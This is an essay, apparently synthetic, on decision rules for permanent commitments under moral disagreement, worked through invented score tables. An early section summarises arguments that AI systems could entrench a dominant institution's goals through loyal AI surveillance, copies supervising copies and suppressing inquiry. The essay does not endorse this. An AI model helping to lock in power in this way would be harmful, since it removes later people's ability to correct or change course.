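# Robust Decision Rules for Choosing Permanent Commitments Under Moral Disagreement

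## The choice of what to fix forever

Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer realistically change some value, institution or division of power. A society may drift into lock-in or choose it by making a permanent commitment, which is a decision made deliberately so that later people cannot undo it. Constitutions, treaties and religious foundations often aim at permanence, but each has needed successors willing to maintain it. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove that need. If so, some generation may have to decide what, if anything, to fix for an extremely long time, and may have to do so while thoughtful people still disagree about which moral theory is right.

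### Why AI might make permanence possible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the fullest argument that this could happen. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that, given AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not predict that anyone will do so.

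Writing preserves too little of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates, but a stored digital mind could answer such questions. An institution could keep AI systems that had spent a long time learning what its founders meant, and start up a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. Copying errors pose little threat, because if the institution keeps several copies of the data and goes by the majority reading, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Spreading the copies over many sites protects them against local disasters, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe them out.

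A stored goal also needs something to act on it. Past regimes relied on people, who die and who have other desires. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than Aten, and after his death the traditional practices gradually returned. AI systems could replace people in this role only if their builders solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that solving a relatively simple version would be enough. In their view, human-level systems suffice, a near match of values may be good enough, and an institution that can forbid rival AI can use slow and expensive methods to check its own. To stop values from drifting as the systems learn, the institution could reset them often, have copies less exposed to new information supervise more-exposed ones, or brief many copies in different ways and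 compare their verdicts. If it were worried enough about drift, it could halt philosophical inquiry altogether.

It then has to survive, and here the argument assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, so it could carry out whatever surveillance it needed. Global natural disasters are rare, and they usually threaten people by filling the sky with dust for years, which would matter little to machines with an energy source other than the sun.

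Finnveden and colleagues consider the memory and survival steps solid and the alignment step somewhat less certain. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant civilization could last that long. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

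Trillion-year estimates of how long an AI institution could last are hard to rely on. Nobody has observed a long-lived AI institution, so the case rests on inference from known engineering and from how human institutions have failed. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI values are too, new experience might change them. Careful moral reflection may lead everyone to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values. A highly centralized world might also be vulnerable to a single devastating hack. No dominant institution exists, and Finnveden and colleagues regard agreement among rival powers as a larger obstacle than cost. But the practical question remains, because even a commitment that lasted only a few thousand years would bind everyone it affected.

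Smaller steps could also create permanent commitments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how two states could verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty that would persist even if both came to regret it. It also argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while human deliberation would speed up far less. On that forecast, people would have to choose what to fix permanently well before they had settled their moral disagreements.

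The definition of lock-in is disputed. Finnveden and colleagues say lock-in happens when a feature of the long-run future goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* depends on whether anyone can still make a change, and the one used above is closer to his. A reflective society that has settled its values but remains free to revise them is locked in under the first definition but not under Ord's. Whether people can still make a change seems the better test for permanent commitments, because later people's complaint would be that they cannot undo the decision.

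### Three moral views

Three simplified moral views are enough to show why people might disagree about such a commitment. Each represents a family of more careful theories.

*Total welfare* holds that people should create as much wellbeing as possible, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. *Suffering first* prioritizes preventing extreme suffering over creating more happiness. *Self-government* holds that no one may make choices that permanently bind others, even kind and well-informed choices.

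Suppose a civilization could dedicate everything it will ever own to producing happy lives. If total welfare matters most, this might be the best act in history. If self-government matters most, it wrongs every later person who would have chosen otherwise, however happy that person is. If reducing suffering comes first, the verdict depends on whether the plan allows some agony for the sake of greater total welfare.

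None of these views is obviously correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that nobody should be nearly certain about contested moral questions, because ethics is hard and equally informed and reflective people reach different answers. People are also generally overconfident. In psychological research that the book cites, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. No one can check moral beliefs in the same way, but people are probably overconfident about those too.

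### Averaging across moral views

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a moral view is correct. A view's score for an option measures how choiceworthy the option is, meaning how strong the reasons for choosing it are on that view.

MacAskill and colleagues reject simply acting on the view with the highest credence, because doing so ignores how much is at stake. If an option is slightly better than the alternatives on a view with 51% credence but a grave wrong on a view with 49% credence, choosing it looks reckless. They prefer to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each view's score for an option by the credence in that view, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest sum.

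For example, a council might have to write a charter for newly settled territory. It could adopt a permanent charter that devotes the territory to wellbeing, or a renewable charter that each generation may rewrite. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are invented for illustration.

| | Total welfare | Self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent charter | 90 | 10 |
| Renewable charter | 60 | 80 |

With a credence of 0.6 in total welfare and 0.4 in self-government, the permanent charter has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58. The renewable charter has a higher expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 68.

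The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. Expected value is the standard way to handle that uncertainty, and it seems to work for necessary truths as well. Someone who has not calculated the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the digit is not a matter of chance. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat uncertainty about moral truths differently.

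Some philosophers reject decision rules for moral uncertainty altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* outlines the position of Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, who hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on that person's beliefs about them. They may be right about individual obligation, but their view is little help to a council whose members each believe their own principles are the true ones.

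### Where a permanent choice strains the rule

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule for cases where the credences are well defined and the differences in value between options can be measured within each view and compared across views. A permanent commitment makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

The first problem is setting the credences. In the charter example, the two options tie when the credence in total welfare is 0.7. The renewable charter wins by 68 to 58 at 0.6, and the permanent one wins by 74 to 64 at 0.8. It is hard to imagine evidence that would establish 0.8 over 0.6. It is also unclear whose credence should count, since people's credences differ and the commitment would also bind people who do not exist yet.

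Next, the scores have to share a unit. An intertheoretic comparison is a claim that a gain on one moral view is larger than, equal to or smaller than a gain on another. The table makes such a comparison, because the 70-point gap between the charters on self-government counts for more than twice the 30-point gap on total welfare. Halving the self-government scores to 5 and 40 doesn't change how self-government ranks the charters, but at a credence of 0.6 in total welfare, the permanent charter now wins by 56 to 52. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging incomparable scores to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

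Philosophers have proposed several repairs. One is to use a value that the theories share as a common measure. If two theories both value welfare and only one also values beauty, a unit of welfare can serve as that measure. This might connect total welfare with suffering first, since both count agony as bad. It helps much less with self-government, which is concerned with who decides. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each view's scores so that the gap between its best and worst available options is the same for every view. With only two charters to choose from, whichever view has more credence then decides the outcome, so at 0.6 the permanent charter wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the serious objection that this method can weigh the same two views differently from one choice to the next, which may lead to a series of choices that is worse, on every view, than an available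 alternative. A later proposal equalizes the variance of each view's scores over all possible options, but it needs some way to weight those options, and no choice of weights is obviously right.

Self-government raises a further problem because it may not come in amounts. Some moral theories only rank options or sort them into permitted and forbidden, so they contain no amounts for the numbers in the right-hand column to represent. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that a credible theory could be so thin. A theory that merely ranked giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, could not represent how much worse the bombing is. The paper suggests giving such theories a range of scores instead of exact ones. Even with a common unit, a theory that assigns vast stakes to one option can dominate the average at a small credence.

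Finally, nobody can correct the errors, which makes a wrong input more harmful. This does not refute the rule, because its defenders can count irreversibility against an option when they score it. A council that adopted the renewable charter could revise its credences and rewrite the text. Under the permanent charter, its successors could redo the calculation and get a better answer, but could not act on it. Experience would not have prepared the council well either, since feedback about a decision's very long-run effects is much harder to get than feedback about its early ones.

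### Uncertainty about morality and uncertainty about consequences

The analysis so far concerns moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which view is right. There is also empirical uncertainty about what a commitment would cause. The permanent charter's score of 90 on total welfare is accurate only if the territory would produce happy lives for as long as the charter lasted. If its administrators misread the founders, or if drift set in after ten thousand years, the score would be far too high, and progress in ethics would not reveal the error.

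Moral and empirical uncertainty are not always easy to tell apart. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. A council that wanted to ban extreme suffering would face the same difficulty with digital minds. Separating the two where possible is still worthwhile, because moral argument can reduce moral uncertainty, while empirical uncertainty calls for forecasting and testing.

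Either kind of uncertainty can be deep, meaning that the evidence supports no single probability distribution. A correct probability may exist that nobody can find precisely enough, or the evidence may not determine one. A common model of the second case uses a set of probability distributions, which gives each option a range of expected values. If the council can say only that its credence in total welfare is between 0.6 and 0.8, the permanent charter's expected choiceworthiness ranges from 58 to 74 and the renewable charter's from 64 to 68. Which charter ranks higher depends on which credence in that interval is used. MacAskill and colleagues accept that imprecise credences would require a departure from their rule. Robust decision rules, such as minimax regret and robust satisficing, are among the candidates to replace it.

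### Six candidate commitments

The options run from fixing nearly everything to fixing nothing.

- One goal: dedicate all resources permanently to the aim of a single moral view.
- Ban: permanently forbid extreme suffering and leave other matters to later people.
- Division of resources: give each moral view a permanent share to use as it recommends.
- Power-sharing agreement: have rivals promise to share power before any of them knows who will come out ahead.
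- Procedure: fix only how later people make decisions, for instance by democratic vote, and leave the decisions to them.
- Wait: fix nothing yet, and keep the other five available for as long as possible.

Several of these resemble the examples in *AGI and Lock-in* of goals that AI could preserve, which include democratic decision-making and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that an institution would do good if it resisted every source of change except a few endorsed ones, such as voting or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. This complicates the bottom of the list, because a civilization that wants to fix nothing may still have to stop others from fixing something first.

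## The decision rules, worked on one table

The table below scores four of the six candidate commitments on the three moral views. It omits the division of resources and the power-sharing agreement because their scores would depend on the shares and terms people agreed on. All the scores are invented, and the verdicts computed from them show how the rules behave. Nobody who proposed or studied the rules applied them to these options.

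| | Total welfare | Suffering first | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Procedure | 75 | 45 | 85 |
| Wait | 50 | 30 | 95 |

One goal here means devoting everything to total welfare, so it scores 100 on that view and 0 on the other two. Ban scores highest on suffering first. It loses points on self-government because later people can never lift it, and on total welfare because they may use their remaining freedom badly. Procedure scores a little below Wait on self-government because it permanently sets how people decide. Wait scores poorly on suffering first because someone may cause extreme suffering before anyone has forbidden it.

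Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, says it is close to universally accepted that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. This principle eliminates none of the options in the table, because Ban, Wait and One goal are each best on one view, and Procedure beats each of them on two of the three views. Manski adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining options, which is why there are several competing rules.

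### Rules that need no credences

The score of option a on moral view v is s(a, v). Maximin chooses the option with the highest minimum s(a, v) over all views. The lowest scores are 0 for One goal, 50 for Ban, 45 for Procedure and 30 for Wait, so maximin chooses Ban.

The statistician Abraham Wald brought maximin into decision theory while working out, between 1939 and 1950, how to turn data into decisions without knowing the true state of the world. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) relaxed the theory's conditions so that it covered most of the statistical problems in the literature. Leonard Savage, another statistician, objected in 1951 that Wald's rule was "ultra-pessimistic", according to session notes from cemmap, a London research centre for econometric methods. He complained that in some cases a person who followed it would act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant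 evidence they had. The complaint applies here, since maximin would pick Ban even for a civilization that had become 99% confident in self-government.

Maximin also gives too much weight to any scenario in which every option does badly. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a disaster that leaves all options with very high costs. Maximin then chooses whichever option is slightly less bad in the disaster, even if it is much worse in most other scenarios. A moral view on which all four options are bad could have the same effect. Suppose we add one that scores Wait at 8, Ban and Procedure at 6, and One goal at 5. Maximin now picks Wait because it scores two points more than the next-best options on that view, even though the view hardly distinguishes the four.

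Minimax regret, which goes back to a 1951 paper by Savage, avoids this. The regret of option a on view v is the highest score any available option has on v, minus s(a, v). The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Total welfare | Suffering first | Self-government | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Ban | 50 | 0 | 35 | 50 |
| Procedure | 25 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
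| Wait | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Procedure wins with a largest regret of 45. Adding the harsh view would not change this, because under that view every option scores within 3 points of the best.

Most work on minimax regret concerns uncertain facts, but Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, define it for uncertain values. They consider an automated system that must decide for a user whose utility function is known only to lie in some set. The system computes each decision's regret on every function in the set and chooses the decision whose worst regret is smallest. Replacing the utility functions with moral views gives the calculation above. The analogy is imperfect because a system can narrow down a user's preferences by asking questions, and nobody can settle a moral disagreement that way.

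Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules by simulation. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimizing the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret led to 0.329. The gain is small, and it may not carry over to moral scores, which are not random draws.

A stronger reason to prefer minimax regret is that it requires less comparison between moral views. Maximin compares score levels across views, so it treats Procedure's 45 on suffering first as worse than Ban's 50 on total welfare. Minimax regret compares only how far each option falls short of the best option on each view. Suppose someone argues that every score in the suffering-first column should be 10 points higher, which makes the column 10, 100, 55 and 40. The order of the options and the gaps between them stay the same, so every regret does too, but maximin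 switches to Procedure, whose lowest score is now 55. It is hard to say what would make a zero on one moral theory equal to a zero on another, so a rule that ignores zero points has an advantage. Anderson and Zachary see a similar appeal in regret for electricity planning, where the cost of hydrogen infrastructure would affect a maximin-style rule even though that cost is irrelevant to the decision. Minimax regret still needs a common unit, however, and rescaling one view's scores can change its choice.

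Robust satisficing chooses the option that is good enough on the most views. An option a is good enough on a view v if s(a, v) ≥ t, where t is the bar. Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for searching through options until one is good enough. Researchers at the American policy research organization RAND later recommended robust satisficing for decisions under deep uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) is the fullest philosophical examination of the rule, but it sets aside disagreement about values and considers only uncertainty about facts, so applying the rule to moral views goes beyond its analysis.

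At a bar of 50, Ban passes on all three views and wins. At 70, Procedure wins because it passes on two views and each of the other options passes on one. At 90, Procedure passes on none, and One goal, Ban and Wait tie with one view each.

These verdicts depend heavily on where the bar is. Ban wins outright only if the bar is above 45 and no higher than 50, and Procedure only if it is above 60 and no higher than 75. One goal wins if the bar is above 95, because no other option scores that high on any view. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the RAND researchers on what counts as good enough, and presume that decision-makers set their own bar. One advantage of a bar under moral disagreement is that each view could have its own, set wherever an option becomes acceptable on that view, so nobody would need to compare scores across views.

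### Rules for a range of credences

With a credence of one third in each view, Procedure has the highest expected score at 68.3, followed by Ban at 66.7, Wait at 58.3 and One goal at 33.3. Procedure's lead of 1.7 points is too small to rely on when the credences are in doubt. Suppose instead that a civilization can say only that its credence in each view lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Its credal set contains every distribution within those limits. An expected score is a weighted average, so its highest and lowest values in the set occur at the three corners, where one view has a credence of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each.

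| Expected score | 0.6 on total welfare | 0.6 on suffering first | 0.6 on self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Ban | 60 | 76 | 64 |
| Procedure | 71 | 59 | 75 |
| Wait | 55 | 47 | 73 |

Gamma-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected score across the credal set is highest. It picks Ban, whose lowest expected score is 60, against 59 for the runner-up. A later version of *Econometrics For Decision Making* cites James Berger's 1985 work for the name. Economists call the same rule maxmin expected utility, after a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

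Gamma-maximin gives the same answer as maximin if the credal set contains every possible distribution, and it maximizes expected choiceworthiness if the set contains only one. On this table, the choice changes from Ban to Procedure when the minimum credence for every view rises above 0.25. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives extreme distributions too much influence. Here, Ban's 60 comes from one corner of the credal set and Procedure's 59 from another, and the distributions between the corners don't affect the choice. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, adds that rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely does not require it.

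Maximality and E-admissibility sort options into permitted and forbidden but don't always select a single option. E(a, p) is the expected score of option a on distribution p. Maximality forbids option a only if some other option b has E(b, p) > E(a, p) for every p in the credal set. E-admissibility permits a only if, for at least one p in the set, no option has a higher expected score than a. Decision theorists usually trace maximality to Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, and E-admissibility to Isaac Levi. Mogensen calls E-admissibility the liberal rule.

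The two rules agree on this table. Both forbid One goal and Wait, because Procedure has a higher expected score than either at every corner and therefore everywhere in the set. Both permit Ban, which is best at the corner where suffering first has the most credence, and Procedure, which is best at the other two corners.

A fifth option can separate maximality from E-admissibility. Suppose a compromise scores 65 on every view. Its expected score is then 65 on every distribution, which beats Ban at two corners and Procedure at the remaining one, so maximality permits it. But the better of Ban and Procedure never falls below about 66 on any distribution, so E-admissibility forbids the compromise, even though maximin, gamma-maximin and minimax regret would all choose it. Anyone who thinks a dependable second-best can be a reasonable choice has grounds to prefer maximality here. Mogensen reports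 the opposite complaint, that maximality permits options that are not best on any credence a person might reasonably hold.

Mogensen objects to E-admissibility with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. For a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. No single probability distribution makes both choices best, so E-admissibility rules out this pattern, while maximality allows it.

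Maximality can permit a bad series of choices. In a case from Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If credence in the claim is imprecise enough, maximality permits a person to refuse both bets, one after the other, and miss that gain. Mogensen notes that E-admissibility has the same defect. A civilization that voted separately on two linked clauses of a permanent charter could go wrong in the same way. Gamma-maximin handles Elga's case correctly if the person reasons backward from the second bet, but in other cases it can require people to pay to avoid free information.

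Both permissive rules give less guidance as the credal set grows. If each credence may lie between 0.1 and 0.8, both rules permit all four options. With 0.8 on total welfare, One goal has an expected score of 80 against 73 for Procedure, and with 0.8 on self-government, Wait has 84 against 80. Wait becomes permitted once the minimum credence falls below about 0.17, and One goal once it falls below about 0.14. The rules therefore exclude One goal if the minimum is 0.2 but permit it if the minimum is 0.1, and it is difficult to see what could justify choosing 0.2 over 0.1.

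Mogensen argues that the long-run effects of charitable donations are so uncertain that maximality does not require an impartial donor to prefer buying antimalarial bed nets to paying for sick children's wishes. Some readers take that as a reason to reject maximality, but Mogensen thinks every rival has drawbacks too, and that nobody can rule maximality out.

### When a rejected option changes the choice

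Under minimax regret, Procedure was the best of the four options. Suppose One goal is no longer available. The best remaining score on total welfare is Procedure's 75, so Ban's regret on that view falls from 50 to 25. Ban's largest regret is now 35, on self-government, while Procedure's is still 45 and Wait's is still 60. Ban is now the best option under minimax regret, although no score has changed and the deleted option had the largest regret.

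According to the cemmap notes, Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because it can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a requirement of this kind, contraction consistency, under which an option that is permissible in one set is also permissible in any smaller set that contains it. Minimax regret violates this requirement in the table, because it permits Procedure when One goal is available but not when One goal is removed. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar case with imprecise probabilities, in which a player who minimizes regret is indifferent among three actions but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed.

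Defenders of the rule reply that regret should depend on the menu. If a civilization could have devoted everything to happy lives, choosing Ban gives up 50 points of total welfare. If it never could have, choosing Ban gives up only 25. Someone who cares about total welfare has a weaker complaint in the second case, so the rule is right to assign less regret. On this reply, One goal was relevant all along, because it set the standard for judging the other options by total welfare.

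Theorists have made the reply precise by weakening Chernoff's requirement. Anderson and Zachary report that Jörg Stoye derived minimax regret from eight axioms. One of them applies when, in every scenario, some existing option does at least as well as a new one. Adding the new option then cannot change the decision unless the new option is itself chosen. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a related axiom about options that are never strictly best. Procedure is such an option, since another option beats it on every view, and deleting it would leave the other regrets unchanged. One goal is strictly best on total welfare, so the weaker axiom allows adding or removing it to change the choice among the other options.

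This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a practical problem. Anderson and Zachary warn that when firms compete for a contract, minimax regret lets them manipulate the result by changing which options are listed. A faction that favoured Procedure could do the same by insisting that One goal stay on the list. It would also have to defend One goal's high score, because Ban would win if One goal scored below 95 on total welfare. Comparing the options two at a time doesn't help Procedure. Ban has a smaller maximum regret than each option it is paired with, including Procedure, by 25 to 45.

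It may also be unclear which options belong on the menu. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) ask whether people should still count opportunities they have already given up. Under minimax regret, a civilization that could once impose One goal, but has since dispersed the power to do so, would choose Procedure if it still counted the lost opportunity and Ban if it did not. The case for Procedure under this rule therefore depends on how strong the reasons are for counting One goal as an option.

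The other rules avoid this problem. If One goal is deleted, maximin and gamma-maximin still choose Ban, and Procedure still has the highest expected score. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) classifies maxmin expected utility as menu-independent. However, adding an option can change what maximality permits. With each credence between 0.2 and 0.6, it permits both Ban and Wait if they are the only options, but forbids Wait once Procedure is available. That seems harmless, because Procedure has a higher expected score than Wait on every distribution in the set.

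### How many moral views there are

Robust satisficing has a different weakness, which is that its result can depend on how finely the views are divided. Suffering first could be split into three variants, one that considers only human agony, one that includes animals, and one that includes digital minds. Suppose all three give the four options the same scores as before. There are now five views, and at a bar of 70, Ban passes on the three variants while Procedure passes on total welfare and self-government. Ban wins by three to two, although nobody has learned anything about the options or about ethics.

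Equal credences have the same flaw. If each of the five views has a credence of one fifth, Ban's expected score is 76 and Procedure's is 59. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar difficulty for the rule of following the theory one has most credence in. If slightly different versions of a theory count as separate theories, a person's favourite theory may have less than 1% of their credence.

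Adding an exact copy of a column doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because it cannot change any option's lowest score or largest regret. But both rules are very sensitive to new columns. Anderson and Zachary point out that a small number of scenarios can determine the result of a minimax rule, so an arbitrary choice of scenarios replaces an arbitrary choice of probabilities. Suppose one variant of suffering first ranked Ban best and placed Procedure more than 50 points below it. That variant alone would make minimax regret choose Ban, however few people believed it.

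One way to repair robust satisficing is to let the three variants share one vote, and Procedure then wins again at a bar of 70. But this requires deciding how much weight each view deserves, and those weights look very much like the credences the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether robustness hides a probability

Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about robust satisficing in general. They begin with a related rule, the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966. It gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the states of the world and chooses the option that is best on the largest share of those assignments. Robust satisficing can similarly choose the option that is good enough on the largest share of a credal set.

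A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so comparing shares of it requires a measure of size. With credences between 0.2 and 0.6, the set forms a triangle, and area is a natural measure. If the bar is 65, Procedure's expected score meets it on about 81% of the triangle, and Ban's meets it on about 63%.

But such a measure looks like a probability distribution over probability distributions. Savage argued that anyone who has one already has ordinary probabilities, because they can average over the distributions. Averaging over the whole triangle gives a credence of one third in each moral view. So a civilization that said its evidence supported no single distribution would still end up with one.

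Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a probability measure applies to a sample space, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is realized. Many philosophers who accept imprecise credences deny that a credal set is like this. They think the right response to ambiguous evidence is the whole set, and that no distribution within it is the correct one. If they are right, measuring a share of the set does not show how probable anything is. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive people will find this, noting that researchers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities unknown, which suggests that one distribution is correct and nobody knows which.

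They concede that the reply is weaker when the rule counts states of the world, because exactly one state is true. The reply is also weaker for moral views if exactly one of them is true. Counting views equally then gives the same ranking as assigning each view a credence of one third, scoring an option 1 where it passes and 0 where it fails, and averaging the scores. At a bar of 70, Procedure's average is two thirds and every other option's is one third. Someone who denies that there is a single moral truth could still use the reply, but would have to explain what morally uncertain people are uncertain about.

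The objection does not affect every verdict equally. At a bar of 50, Ban passes on all three views, so it passes regardless of how much credence or how many variants each view has. Hidden weights matter only when an option passes on some views and fails on others, as Procedure does at 70. Robust satisficing can therefore claim to do without credences only where some option passes on every view, and a high enough bar rules that out on a table like this one.

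### Why "good enough" might be better than "best"

People who accept a measure of robustness might still ask why they should count the cases in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Mogensen and Thorstad answer by comparing the distributions in a credal set to voters on a committee. The domain criterion resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

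Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may divide evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other, so listing both does not help the tax alone.

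The same thing can happen to the invented scores. On the credal set with credences between 0.2 and 0.6, Procedure has the highest expected score on about 63% of the area and Ban on about 37%. If we split Procedure into two almost identical versions, perhaps with elections at slightly different intervals, and each is best on half of Procedure's former share, each has about 32% and the domain criterion switches to Ban. Robust satisficing at a bar of 65 still favours both versions of Procedure, which meet the bar on about 81% of the area. This advantage is important because there is no natural limit to how finely people can divide a policy into versions.

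The defence works only if the bar is fixed in advance. RAND researchers usually define "good enough" as low regret, which makes the result depend on the menu again. Suppose an option passes on a view if its regret is at most 35. With all four options available, Ban and Procedure tie, passing on two views each. If One goal is removed, Ban passes on all three views and wins alone. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed bar. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms, not just compared with the alternatives. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

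For moral disagreement, the defence is incomplete. It shows that dividing an option into versions cannot spoil a fixed-bar count, but the trouble with suffering first came from dividing a view, which in the analogy means adding voters, and approval voting does not protect against that. Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that other voting methods may be better, and that many of them need no bar. One common standard is to elect any candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival. Procedure meets this standard on the invented table, since it beats every other option on two views out of three, but approval voting at a bar of 50 elects Ban. Plurality voting does even worse by this standard, because no view ranks Procedure first and so it receives no votes.

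### Measuring how much choice remains

All these rules evaluate options by the moral views that people hold now, but a permanent commitment also affects what later people can choose. Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta proposed a suitable measure of this effect in 1972, in work on planning that Mogensen and Thorstad describe. An early decision typically rules out some long-run plans and leaves others possible. Rosenhead and colleagues defined the robustness of an early decision as the fraction of acceptable end states that can still be reached after it.

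Retained choice is this fraction applied to permanent commitments. If a council considers eight long-run arrangements acceptable and a charter leaves six of them possible, the charter's retained choice is 6/8, or 0.75. Ruling out unacceptable arrangements does not lower retained choice, so a charter can forbid many arrangements and still have a retained choice of 1.

The result depends on who decides what is acceptable. Someone who puts suffering first might reject any arrangement that contains extreme suffering, in which case Ban would retain every acceptable arrangement. Someone who accepts some agony for the sake of much more happiness would count some of the arrangements Ban forbids as losses. Dividing one arrangement into several versions also changes the fraction, just as dividing a moral view changes a count of views. Rosenhead and colleagues noted that their measure is equivalent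 to treating all end states as equally probable and valuing each at 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

Retained choice also measures what people can still reach, however unlikely they are to reach it. Wait forbids nothing, so its retained choice is 1 at the moment of decision, but most of that choice may disappear if a rival then imposes its own permanent commitment.

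## Fixing one moral goal for all resources

A civilization could fix a single moral goal in two ways. It could choose a moral theory now and write that theory's aim into the institutions or AI systems that control all resources, which requires confidence in the theory. Or it could permanently hand control to AI systems and tell them to find out what is good and pursue it, which requires confidence in those systems. The "One goal" option in the shared table of invented scores uses the first method, with total welfare as the theory.

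### When the rules select One goal

If the other two views share the remaining credence equally, One goal has the highest expected choiceworthiness once the credence in total welfare exceeds about 0.72. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores. A supporter of total welfare might object that the table understates the stakes, because the commitment covers everything the civilization will ever own. We can represent this objection by multiplying every total-welfare score by k and leaving the other columns unchanged. One goal then scores 100k on total welfare, Procedure scores 75k, and Ban and Wait score 50k each.

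Under minimax regret, One goal's largest regret stays at 95, on self-government. Procedure's regret on total welfare is 25k, so One goal wins when k exceeds 3.8. Expected score with equal credences switches to One goal later, when k exceeds 5.2. One goal scores 45 points less than Procedure on suffering first and 85 less on self-government, so its 25k advantage on total welfare has to exceed their sum, 130. Minimax regret considers only the largest single loss, so having a second view count against One goal makes no difference.

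| Rule | When it selects One goal |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | k above 3.8 |
| Expected score, equal credences | k above 5.2 |
| Gamma-maximin, credences from 0.2 to 0.6 | k above 8.8 |
| Maximality and E-admissibility, same credences | permitted above about 1.7, and the only permitted option above 12 |
| Maximin | never |
| Robust satisficing, a separate bar for each view | never, at ordinary bars |

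Minimax regret also does not depend on how credible total welfare is. With a credence of 0.01 in total welfare, expected score would select One goal only once k passed about 257, but minimax regret would still switch to it at k = 3.8.

Maximin chooses Ban however large k becomes, because One goal's lowest score is still 0. But this result depends on where each view's zero is. If the same supporter expressed total welfare as losses from the best outcome, One goal would score 0, Procedure −25k, and Ban and Wait −50k. Maximin would then select One goal for any positive k.

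Setting a separate threshold for each moral view protects better against changes of scale. If a score of 70 is good enough on total welfare, then multiplying that view's scores by *k* raises the threshold to 70*k*, and the same options pass as before. Fixing one goal wins only if the thresholds are above 75, 90 and 95 on the three views, so that no other option passes on any of them.

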